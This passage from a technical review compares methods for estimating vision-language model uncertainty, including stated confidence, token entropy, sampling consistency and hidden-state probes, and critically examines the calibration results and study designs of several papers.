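A single threshold for all tasks does worse. With the threshold fitted on the pooled questions, KLE correctly flags a wrong answer or passes a right one in 70.2% of cases, compared with 66.6% for P(True) and 64.9% for token entropy at $T = 1$. Never flagging an answer scores 61.0%, the average accuracy of the models. On ScienceQA, the best single method, token entropy, scores 85.7%, which is 0.8 points above never flagging, and P(True) scores 64.3%, about 20 points below never flagging. On FSVQA200, KLE is 5 points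 below never flagging.

Converting the scores into probabilities doesn't help either. After a conversion fitted on the same pooled questions, every method has a calibration error between 0.11 and 0.13, and always predicting the average error rate gives 0.11.

### Choosing the method by length

Seifi and colleagues use these results to choose an uncertainty score by answer length. For answers of up to five words, they use maximum token entropy from a second pass at $T = 1$, and for longer answers they use P(True). Each of three length bins (up to 5 words, 6 to 60, more than 60) has its own threshold and its own conversion of the score into a probability. This method takes two passes and has an AUROC of 0.74 over all sets, the same as KLE with eleven passes.

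An optional third pass asks the question again and allows the model to answer "unknown". If it does, the system treats the original answer as certainly wrong, whatever its score. Abstention is weak on its own, with an AUROC of 0.60, because it only sorts answers into two groups. Adding it to the recipe raises AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79 overall, from 0.76 to 0.81 on short answers and from 0.72 to 0.79 on sentences. On long answers, where models rarely abstain, the gain is 0.01. The recipe leaves out stated confidence because the models gave the maximum number about 81% of the time.

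The override leaves coverage at 0.48. Coverage at a 20% limit depends on errors among the answers with the lowest uncertainty, and abstention evidently removes few of those. It moves errors from the middle of the ranking to the end, which improves AUROC but doesn't let the system answer more questions.

The study chose the method for each bin using results on the same six sets it used to evaluate the recipe, and the pool used to set the thresholds overlaps with those sets. The recipe's lead over KLE could therefore shrink on new tasks. Its exact composition seems to matter little. Replacing P(True) with KLE or semantic entropy for long answers changes AUROC by at most 0.01 and raises the number of passes to five or six.

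### Limits of the comparison

In the study, token scores do best on the shortest answers and sampling does best on long ones. LM-Polygraph reports a similar order on text, which suggests that answer length matters more than the presence of an image, but the study has no matched text-only control to test this. It also doesn't separate misreadings of the image from gaps in knowledge.

The twelve models come from only two series, which are not fully independent because some InternVL checkpoints build on Qwen language models. All are open-weight. The method needs token probabilities, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a commercial service that withholds them.

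A single text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged entailment for every sampling-based method, including image-aware ones such as VL-Uncertainty, which a later section covers. If it groups answers badly, all of these methods perform worse, and the study doesn't test another judge. The odd values on MM-Vet suggest this may be a real problem.

The long-answer sets are small. With 60 questions, about 34 of them answered correctly, a standard approximation gives an uncertainty of roughly ±0.07 for one model's AUROC. For the 200 sentence questions, it is roughly ±0.04. Averaging over twelve models reduces this uncertainty only partly, because they all answer the same questions. The reported spread across seeds, at most 0.01, reflects random sampling, not the choice of questions. Differences of 0.02 between KLE and P(True) on long answers are therefore too small to show which is better. Answers were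 also cut off at 170 tokens, a limit the Qwen3-VL models reached on almost all long questions, so some of the long answers the judge marked were incomplete.

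## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

Seifi and colleagues compared twelve models and found that they usually stated the maximum confidence. All twelve were open-weight, so anyone using them can rely on token probabilities instead. Stated confidence matters most for commercial services that don't provide those probabilities, so the early tests of it in VLMs used commercial models.

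### The first test and the direction of the error

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024, *Overconfidence is Key*) tested two new VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, on 39 questions about photographs of scenes in Japan. They named the set Japanese Uncertain Scenes (JUS). The photographs came from private sources, so neither model could have trained on them. Many of the questions are nearly impossible, such as how many birds are in a large flock, and a sensible answer would express doubt. Each prompt ended by asking for a confidence between 0 and 100%.

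ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can't show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro added the net calibration error (NCE), which keeps the sign:

$$\mathrm{NCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m).$$

A negative NCE means overconfidence. NCE equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, so a model that is overconfident by 30 points on half its answers and underconfident by 30 points on the other half scores 0. NCE is therefore useful only alongside ECE. When the two have the same magnitude, the errors in all bins have the same sign, so none have cancelled.

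Both models were overconfident. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 62.6%, an ECE of 0.113 and an NCE of −0.113. Gemini was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 88.4%, an ECE of 0.384 and an NCE of −0.384. With 39 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain much of GPT-4V's gap between confidence and accuracy, but not Gemini's. GPT-4V also scored better because of replies like the one about the birds, where it declined to count them and wrote 0%, which counts as perfect calibration. When shown five octopuses, it answered "1 octopus" with 100% confidence.

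Such errors also occurred without images. In the same paper, the text model GPT-3.5 solved 25% of a set of maths word problems, but its mean confidence was 99.8%. On sentiment analysis, GPT-4 was underconfident by 13.5 points.

### Fourteen models and three kinds of training

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, ran a much larger test on fourteen models, grouped by training. Eight are instruction-tuned, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, InternVL3-78B and four Qwen-VL models. Four are text reasoners, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering: OpenAI's o1, Kimi-VL-Thinking and two versions of Skywork-R1V. The other two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are visual reasoners, which can use the image itself while reasoning.

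The test covers four domains: images (MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU), video (VideoMMMU, with 32 frames per video), factual questions (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics (MathVista and MathVision). It also has three scenarios. In the general scenario, the question is text beside an image. In the embedded scenario, the whole question is printed inside the image. In the aligned scenario, the same content appears once as an image and once as text.

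Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and then give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The prompts include a sample output with "80%" in the confidence field. Averaging the calibration errors by group, over the ten models in the paper's main comparison, gives this:

| ECE, general scenario | o3 | o4-mini | Text reasoners (3) | Instruction-tuned (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
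| VideoMMMU | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Visual SimpleQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| MathVista | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MathVision | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The visual reasoners, o3 and o4-mini, are better calibrated than the other models on every benchmark, and higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On MMMU-Pro, o3 and o1 have similar accuracy (73.7% and 70.4%), but their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.25. However, there are only two visual reasoners, and they differ a great deal. On MathVision, o4-mini's calibration error is closer to o1's (0.45) than to o3's. Both visual reasoners come from one company, which has not published how it trained them, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning with images may be the cause, but so may any other difference between o3's training and that of the other models.

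A bit of arithmetic shows what o3 does differently. The gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its ECE, so accuracy plus ECE is a ceiling on mean confidence. A model that is overconfident in every bin sits exactly at the ceiling, as GPT-4V and Gemini did on JUS. MMMU-Pro comes in three versions of increasing difficulty, with four options, with ten options, and with ten options and the question printed in the image:

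| | Accuracy (%), 4 options / 10 options / in image | Ceiling on mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 / 65.0 / 59.5 | 96.5 / 97.1 / 96.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.5 / 55.1 / 44.5 | 93.5 / 93.8 / 94.1 |
| o1 | 77.7 / 70.4 / 64.4 | 95.1 / 94.9 / 94.7 |
| o4-mini | 78.5 / 68.7 / 66.3 | 88.3 / 86.1 / 85.8 |
| o3 | 80.4 / 73.7 / 67.6 | 86.4 / 78.4 / 75.3 |

InternVL3's accuracy falls by 21 points from the easiest version to the hardest, but the ceiling on its stated confidence changes by less than one point. It probably states about 94% confidence whatever the question. GPT-4.1 and o1 behave the same way. Only o3 clearly lowers its confidence as the questions get harder, by up to 11 points as its accuracy falls by 13.

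The newer instruction-tuned models have not improved on Gemini Pro Vision in this respect. They may be right more often than the models of 2023, but they still state confidence in the nineties. Text reasoning also makes little difference. Kimi-VL-Thinking has a lower ECE on ten-option MMMU-Pro than its instruction-tuned counterpart, 0.43 against 0.49, but this 0.06 drop is about the same size as its 6.5-point gain in accuracy.

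Stated confidence can help separate correct answers from wrong ones even when the confidence values are inaccurate. On ten-option MMMU-Pro, its AUROC is 0.80 for o3, 0.79 for o4-mini and 0.69 for GPT-4.1, but 0.53 for Qwen2-VL-7B, which is close to guessing. These values barely change when the question is printed inside the image (0.80 for o3, 0.69 for GPT-4.1). A user could therefore filter out some of GPT-4.1's wrong answers by setting a confidence threshold, even though its stated confidence is far too high.

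### The same content as text and as an image

For the aligned scenario, Xuan and colleagues used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents each problem both as an image and as text. A function appears as a plot or a formula, a chess position as a picture of the board or a list of moves, and a network as a drawing or a matrix. Because the same model answers both versions, this comes close to the matched text control that the twelve-model comparison lacked.

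| IsoBench, image / text | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 / 85.9 | 0.216 / 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7 / 78.2 | 0.431 / 0.200 |
| InternVL3-78B | 54.1 / 76.8 | 0.412 / 0.198 |
| o1 | 69.0 / 87.2 | 0.265 / 0.109 |
| o3 | 79.5 / 89.7 | 0.037 / 0.081 |

For most models, calibration error is about twice as high with images as with text. The difference seems to come from accuracy rather than stated confidence, though Xuan and colleagues treat it as a gap between modalities. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 97% with images and 98% with text, while its accuracy was more than 24 points higher with text. With text, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.008 on functions written as formulas, where it is right 99.1% of the time, and 0.534 on chess tasks, where it is right 41.1% of the time. Text makes most of the problems easier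 without making the model better at judging its own answers. It also sometimes includes information that the model would otherwise have to get from the image. For example, the text version of one physics item includes the fact that the temperature of each salmon increased, which the model would have to read from a diagram in the image version.

The result is still bad for the user, because the model misreads plots and drawings that it would handle easily as formulas, and its stated confidence does not reflect this. o3 is again the exception, though its calibration is not perfect. On formulas it is right 99.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.075, so it must be underconfident there.

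Xuan and colleagues ran Visual SimpleQA with and without images, which allows a similar comparison of how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Of the thirteen models that answered both versions, six had a lower AUROC with images, including o3 (0.92 on text, 0.84 on images), and seven had a higher one. Images had no consistent effect on ranking, although most models were worse calibrated with them.

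### Asking about the image first

Xuan and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence scores with a two-stage prompting method. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description. It then does the task and gives a final confidence that takes the first rating into account. The researchers tested this on the image version of IsoBench with two Qwen2.5-VL models, and compared it with the usual single prompt, with asking for three guesses and a confidence for each, and with asking for a confidence rating in a second turn (self-reflection).

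| ECE (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.467 (47.7) | 0.431 (53.7) |
| Three guesses | 0.462 (49.6) | 0.447 (51.1) |
| Self-reflection | 0.436 (47.7) | 0.402 (52.3) |
| Image first, then task | 0.424 (49.2) | 0.365 (57.0) |

The two-stage prompt has the lowest calibration error for both models. About half of the gain on the larger model comes from accuracy, which rises by 3.3 points while ECE falls by 0.066. Self-reflection lowers the highest mean confidence slightly more, to 92.5% against 93.5% for the two-stage prompt. The two-stage prompt is better calibrated because it gets more answers right, but it hardly improves how well the model's stated confidence reflects what it can't see. At an ECE of 0.365, that confidence is still useless for judging the model's reliability, and a different prompt is unlikely to make Qwen2.5-VL match o3.

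### Stated and internal confidence on degraded images

Making images worse tests more directly whether a model's confidence follows what it can see. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) added noise, blur or JPEG compression to images at five levels of severity. They asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus 36 easy questions from a standard dataset and the 29 JUS questions that don't involve counting, and marked the answers by hand.

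As the corruptions became more severe, accuracy fell while stated confidence stayed fairly stable, so calibration error rose. Confidence dropped in some cases, but more slowly than accuracy. The effect was small for blur and compression on the easy questions but clear for all three corruptions on JUS. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reports a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise is added to the image, it reports nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence.

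These numbers probably understate the problem, because Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of accuracy and ECE, and the models sometimes refused to answer, mostly on badly corrupted images. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and had the lowest ECE there. The remaining JUS questions ask for a count, and the models had to give a 95% confidence interval. In most conditions, including clean images, fewer than 25% of the intervals contained the right number, often because the model guessed well but gave far too narrow an interval.

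The commercial services didn't provide token probabilities, so this test couldn't show whether the models had internal signs of uncertainty that they did not state. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, looked for such signs in two open-weight models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in a photograph from four options, and the test used 100 photographs. The 19 conditions were the clean images and six kinds of damage that phone cameras produce, such as low light, glare and motion blur, at three levels each. The study measured internal confidence as the mean probability of the tokens in the answer.

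Qwen2-VL-2B stated a mean confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM mostly didn't state one at all; in a small pilot, only one attempt in five produced a readable number. For Qwen2-VL-2B, internal confidence ranked answers much better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.49 on clean images. That particular comparison means little, since accuracy was 0.99 and the AUROC depends on a single wrong answer. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, and at least three of them have this problem. A bootstrap that resamples one wrong answer can only repeat it, so the reported intervals are much too narrow. The conditions with more errors are better evidence:

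| Qwen2-VL-2B, severest level except where noted | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, middle level | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Resampling | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence performs clearly better in the first four rows, even though each has only 7 to 13 wrong answers. SmolVLM's internal confidence was weaker, and in several conditions it was indistinguishable from chance.

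The last row is the most relevant to misseeing. In severe low light, the model's accuracy fell by 77 points, to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 3 points and internal confidence by 6, so the internal signal barely drops either, and it loses its ability to find errors. Ferdous advises checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, which seems right. The paper's abstract gives the internal AUROC as 0.92 to 0.99, but that range excludes this condition.

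Rescaling can't correct the numbers either. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean images, where the model was slightly underconfident, and this cut ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so a confidence of 0.87 becomes 0.98. In severe low light, where 22% of answers were right, the same temperature raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

### What reasoning does to confidence

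Xuan and colleagues found that models which reason with images are the best calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, makes VLMs overconfident. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different comparisons and mostly different scores.

Every model in the 2025 paper reasoned step by step, so the paper compares models with different training but not the same model with and without reasoning. Welch and colleagues ran four open-weight models, Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with and without a prompt to reason first. They judged uncertainty scores mainly by PRR, which measures only ranking. On MathVista, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Their "self-reported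 confidence" score is the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer, so it is a form of P(True), not a number that the model writes.

They attribute the fall to what they call implicit answer conditioning. Write $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The model's overall probability of an answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r),$$

but after reasoning, the token probabilities give only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. If a model reads a meter and six of ten reasoning texts conclude 4817 and four conclude 4317, each answer may get a probability of 0.99 from its own text. The doubt is in which text the model writes, and sequence probability no longer includes it. Sampling several texts brings it back. Consistency, the share of ten answers that agree with the majority, rose from a PRR of 0.35 to 0.68 in the same MathVista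 test.

Welch and colleagues tested the explanation by editing the reasoning. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, they took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out those mentions and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The PRR of sequence probability was 0.50 without reasoning, 0.14 with it and 0.48 after blanking. Blanking the same number of random tokens gave only 0.21. This is strong evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA. The test is less clear on MathVista because random blanking did a lot of damage by itself.

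Their appendix also reports calibration, which allows a comparison with the 2025 paper. The table shows ECE averaged over the four models and the two benchmarks in each column, first without reasoning and then with it. The task in Oxford-IIIT Pet is to identify the breed of a cat or dog.

| ECE, without → with reasoning | MMMU-Pro and MathVista | OK-VQA and Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.31 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.24 |
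| Self-judgement ("yes" or "no") | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.28 → 0.34 |
| Consistency | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.20 |

Self-judgement, the measure here most similar to stated confidence, becomes better calibrated in all eight combinations of model and benchmark in the first column, and worse in six of eight in the second. The first column has the kind of exam and mathematics questions that dominate the 2025 paper, so the two studies agree where their tasks overlap and their scores are most similar. Welch and colleagues found overconfidence in the probabilities of the answer tokens, but no systematic inflation in self-judgement.

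Better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking, however. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is trained to reason, has a lower ECE for self-judgement than the ordinary model without reasoning (0.19 against 0.33), but also a lower PRR (0.29 against 0.47). It is right 80% of the time instead of 64%, so high confidence fits its accuracy better even if that confidence is less useful for identifying wrong answers. But in the 2025 paper, o3 beats o1 on both measures on MMMU-Pro. The two studies' results may differ because of o3's training or because a written number measures confidence differently from the probability of "yes". Neither study can settle this, because neither tests the same model's written confidence with and without reasoning.

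The 2025 paper reports MathVista accuracies of 47.1% for InternVL3-78B and 50.0% for o3, while Welch and colleagues report 62.6% for the much smaller InternVL3-9B, also with reasoning. The two studies may have used different questions, but the gap suggests that one of them graded many answers incorrectly. If the 2025 paper graded too strictly, its MathVista calibration errors are too high for every model, and grading errors partly explain o3's poor AUROC on MathVista (0.59, against 0.82 on MathVision).

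Reasoning may also make the answer depend less on the image. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) marked the relevant part of the image in 900 questions and measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) three reasoning VLMs gave to it. This attention fell by 53% to 91% between the first word of reasoning and the end of the answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of the drop is unavoidable because attention is also spread over the growing text, and attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses. Still, the result is consistent with models answering from their own reasoning text.

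The entropy of the answer tokens alone was an unreliable sign of errors in that study, but the mean entropy over the reasoning and the answer together was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This mean can be computed from a single pass, and it captures some of the uncertainty that the final answer doesn't show. It doesn't detect every misreading. In one example, a model compares two maps, one of them altered to mislead it, and its entropy-based confidence is 87.2% when it gets the altered map wrong and 90.2% when it gets the original right.

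## Probes trained on hidden states

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, clearly beat every other method in some studies. How much of that lead they would keep in other settings depends on the labeled examples they are trained on.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, researchers run the model on thousands of questions and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each one. People or an LLM judge mark the answers right or wrong. The researchers then train a classifier on one part of the questions to predict these marks from the hidden states. They use a second part to choose the layer and a third, held out until the end, to compute the AUROC.

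That third part is essential because a probe can fit its training questions well without having learned to detect wrong answers. Each hidden state of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, has 4,096 numbers. Given 600 training questions, a linear classifier with one weight for each number can almost always separate the wrong answers from the right ones perfectly, even if the right/wrong labels are random.

What a probe can detect depends on which token's hidden state it uses. The hidden state at the last token of the question can reflect that the question is hard, but not that a particular answer is wrong. The state at the last token of the answer is computed from the whole answer, while the state at a single word in a long description mostly reflects that word.

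### The first comparison on VLMs

Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare token-level scores, sampling and probes on VLMs, in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*. They used MiniGPT-4v and four versions of LLaVA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Their probe is a small network with three hidden layers that takes the model's last-layer hidden state at the final token as input. They trained it on about two thirds of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

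Two of the datasets, POPE and GQA, have yes-or-no answers. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in a photograph ("Is there a chair in the figure?"). The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, from common objects in another, and from objects that usually appear with what the photograph shows in the third, called adversarial. GQA's questions also cover attributes and relations.

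The other two datasets have long answers. M-HalDetect has about 3,000 answers, four sentences long on average, with labels for each part. Li and colleagues made the other, the Image-Hallucination Annotation Dataset (IHAD). They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs in about five sentences each, and annotators labeled every sentence.

The table gives AUC-PR averaged over four models for the yes-or-no sets and five for the long answers. "Sampling" is the sampling-based score that did best on M-HalDetect. It uses a classifier to estimate how strongly ten sampled answers contradict each sentence.

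| AUC-PR | Chance | Mean token entropy | Mean token probability | Sampling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.94 | – | 0.97 |
| POPE, popular | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.91 | – | 0.96 |
| POPE, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.87 | – | 0.92 |
| GQA | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.76 | – | 0.80 |
| M-HalDetect, sentences | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| M-HalDetect, whole answers | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 | – | 0.88 |
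| IHAD, whole descriptions | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – | 0.93 |

The probe scores higher than the other methods in every comparison. On single sentences it leads sampling by 15 points, with a range of 13 to 20 across the five models. On IHAD it scores 0.93, but the chance level there is 0.83 because 83% of the descriptions contain at least one error.

The comparison is also uneven. The probe learned from roughly 8,000 marked sentences of M-HalDetect before the test, while the other scores used none.

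### Answers the model did not write

Li and colleagues entered each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the probabilities and hidden states the models computed for each version. They did not collect the models' own answers, which explains the odd contrast between the entropy and probability columns.

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. The entropy at that position is 0.33 whichever word follows, so the right and wrong entries get the same score. Entropy therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 over complete pairs, for any model. The table's values of 0.49 and 0.50 follow from the design, so they don't measure how well entropy works as a method.

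The probability score separates the two entries, at 0.11 for "Yes" and 2.30 for "No" (the negative logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1), but it measures whether the model agrees with an answer. If a model gets 85 of 100 questions right, the 200 entries include 100 wrong answers, 85 of which the model would not have given. Those 85 get doubtful scores only because the model can do the task. The other 15 are the mistakes a user would encounter, and each gets a safer score than the right answer to the same question. The 0.87 to 0.94 on POPE therefore mostly reflects how well the models recognise objects.

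The probe may benefit in the same way, since the hidden state after an unexpected "No" can carry a trace of the mismatch. Information about the test questions may also have leaked into training. If every question had appeared in both forms, exactly half of the entries would be wrong, but the reported share is 48.73%, so the scored sets evidently don't consist of complete pairs. If the split between training and test data separated some pairs, the probe was trained on questions whose other form appeared in the test.

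Most of the long answers have the same problem because other models or people wrote them. The one exception is LLaVA-1.5-7B on IHAD, where the model wrote the descriptions itself. The probe reached 0.94 on whole descriptions, against 0.89 for the best token-level score. This supports the probe, but the evidence is limited because a third of the 500 descriptions contains only about 28 without an error.

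Li and colleagues conclude that the methods are insensitive to who wrote the answer, because for this model some scores did better on M-HalDetect and others on IHAD. But the two datasets also differ in images, prompts and error rates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship.

An experiment in their appendix shows how fragile the probability score is. They added a full stop after "Yes" and "No" and averaged over the two tokens, so half of the average came from a token unrelated to the photograph. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna's score on adversarial POPE fell from 0.92 to 0.54.

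### One wrong word in a sentence

Li and colleagues also found a kind of error that their probe misses. It can't tell "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" from "There is a red orange and a cute kitten" because the two sentences leave almost the same hidden state at the final position. For the same reason, it would miss a misread digit in the middle of a long sentence about a meter.

The obvious remedy is to read more positions. The detectors in *HalLoc* (2025) give each token a separate probability for each type of hallucination, and one version computes these from the last hidden state as the model writes. This requires labels for individual words, which take more work to collect than labels for whole answers.

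### Object questions that the models answered themselves

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of supplied answers by predicting whether a model's own output is correct. It tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, Google's PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports overlapping results. The two papers have the same lead author and code repository, and their POPE figures agree to the third decimal, so they count as one study here.

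| AUROC, adversarial POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe, best layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The probe does far better than sampling on two models but worse on PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues attribute PaliGemma's result to its shallower network, which takes in the image earlier and leaves less separation between right and wrong answers in any one layer. They also tested the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention concentrates on one part of the image. Measures of that concentration scored 0.50, and a network trained on the attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA reached only 0.73.

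However, the baselines look too weak. As on multiple choice, ten samples of a yes-or-no answer only estimate a probability that the model already computes, so agreement among the samples shouldn't rank errors much better than that probability does. Yet agreement reaches 0.78 and the probability only 0.54. Perhaps the models wrote longer replies and the recorded probability belonged to the wrong token, or the baseline contains a mistake.

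A counting example in the same study has a similar problem. LLaVA answers "Four" with probability 0.92 for a picture of three baseball players. The study's explanation is that repeated samples often switch between "Four" and "Three". But the study used top-p sampling at 0.9, and "Four" alone exceeds that threshold, so all ten samples should be "Four".

The probe figures are also hard to reconcile. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scores 0.62, while the best-layer probe scores 0.96. Yet Mann and colleagues recommend layer 31 for LLaVA, which is the last layer if counting starts at 0. One paper describes the main probe as logistic regression and the other as a multi-layer network, which may explain the gap.

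The two papers also describe the data differently. One splits the questions 60/20/20 and chooses the layer on validation data, while the other mentions only an 80/20 split. If the 60/20/20 split applies, the POPE test set has 200 questions. Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of POPE correctly, so it gets about 25 of them wrong, and the probe's AUROC of 0.97 is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way. That uncertainty is too small to erase the probe's lead over sampling on POPE.

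The lead disappears on other kinds of questions. VQAv2 asks everyday questions about photographs, and TextVQA asks about text that appears in them. Each cell gives the AUROC of the answer's probability, then the probe's.

| Probability / probe | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| PaliGemma | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.85 |

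The probe wins three of these six comparisons. On VQAv2, the answer's probability, which requires no training or labeled examples, beats it on two of the three models. The LLaVA and Qwen2-VL probes score above 0.95 on POPE but 0.75 and 0.78 on VQAv2. The two papers also cover LLaVA-Bench but report different results, with PaliGemma's probe scoring 0.83 in one and 0.74 in the other. The benchmark's 90 questions are also too few to support firm conclusions.

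### Why object questions flatter probes

If a probe flags a "yes" as wrong on a yes-or-no question, the correct answer must be "no". If the probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on a model that is right 87% of the time, flipping the answers it flags most strongly could probably raise the model's accuracy by several percentage points. The probe may have learned from the labeled examples to check for objects itself, using the hidden state as input, without measuring the model's uncertainty at all.

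On open questions, detecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. A probe that flags 4317 as a wrong meter reading doesn't produce the correct reading, 4817, and a few hundred labeled examples can't teach a small classifier to read meters.

Probes can also use simpler shortcuts on object questions. Suppose a model says "yes" for 90 of 100 objects that are in the picture and for 30 of 100 that are not. Its "yes" answers are wrong 25% of the time and its "no" answers 12.5% of the time. A probe that detected only the word "yes" would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.59.

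Splitting the POPE sets in Li and colleagues by question also puts the same photographs in the training and test data, because the sets contain six questions about each of 500 images. The objects come from a short list of everyday categories, so a probe can learn which of them the model tends to hallucinate.

### Predicting errors before the answer

If the signal is already present at the end of the question, a system could refuse or call a stronger model without generating anything. Kossen and colleagues applied their semantic entropy probes at that point in text models. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applies accuracy probes at the same point in eight VLMs of 2 to 12 billion parameters. It uses 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, with GPT-4 marking the models' answers. GPT-4's marks matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 examples.

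Three probes read different points in the model. One reads the average output of the vision encoder, which doesn't depend on the question. Another reads the last image token inside the language model, and the third reads the last token of the question, after the language model has combined image and text. When the two language-model probes use the last layer, the average AUROC is 0.69 for both the vision-encoder and image-token probes and 0.87 for the question-token probe. The question-token probe reaches 0.90 or more on seven of the eight models, but on FastVLM-7B it reaches only 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the image-token probe.

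The best layer varies by model. In Gemma-3-12B, the score at the question token rises steadily from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. In Molmo-7B, it peaks at 0.94 halfway through the layers. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word and lose some other information.

Part of the signal must come from the mixture of questions. The models' average error rate is 47% on questions about video and temporal order, 21% on questions of knowledge and identity, and about 7% on questions about attributes such as colour or state. Scoring each question by the average error rate of its type would give an AUROC of about 0.64, not far below the 0.69 from the vision encoder probe. That probe gives the same score to every question about a picture, so it can detect only that a picture is difficult or that it looks like those of a difficult benchmark.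 In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the question token already gives 0.86 in the first layer, before the model has processed much of the image and question together, which also suggests that the mixture of questions contributes to the signal.

The probes also work within question types, so differences between types don't fully explain their performance. The AUROC is 0.86 on the two largest types, attribute recognition and visual understanding, and 0.69 on knowledge and identity. It is 0.71 on questions about relations between objects, which are harder than those about objects or attributes. On video questions it is 0.46, worse than guessing, but the validation data included only about 34 of them.

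The test is easier than deployment would be. Two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow the shortcuts described above. The questions are split 80% for training and 20% for validation, so both sets come from the same six benchmarks. The reported best layers were also chosen on the same data used to compute the reported scores.

The probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to run, less than 1% of the time needed to process the input and generate 100 tokens.

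### A probe without marked answers

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) replaces the marked examples with labels that the method generates itself. Its probe targets objects in image descriptions and reads the hidden state at the first token of each object word, which avoids the problem of the apple and the orange.

For every object mention, the method computes four signals from the hidden states:

- how little the state changes when a uniform grey picture replaces the image
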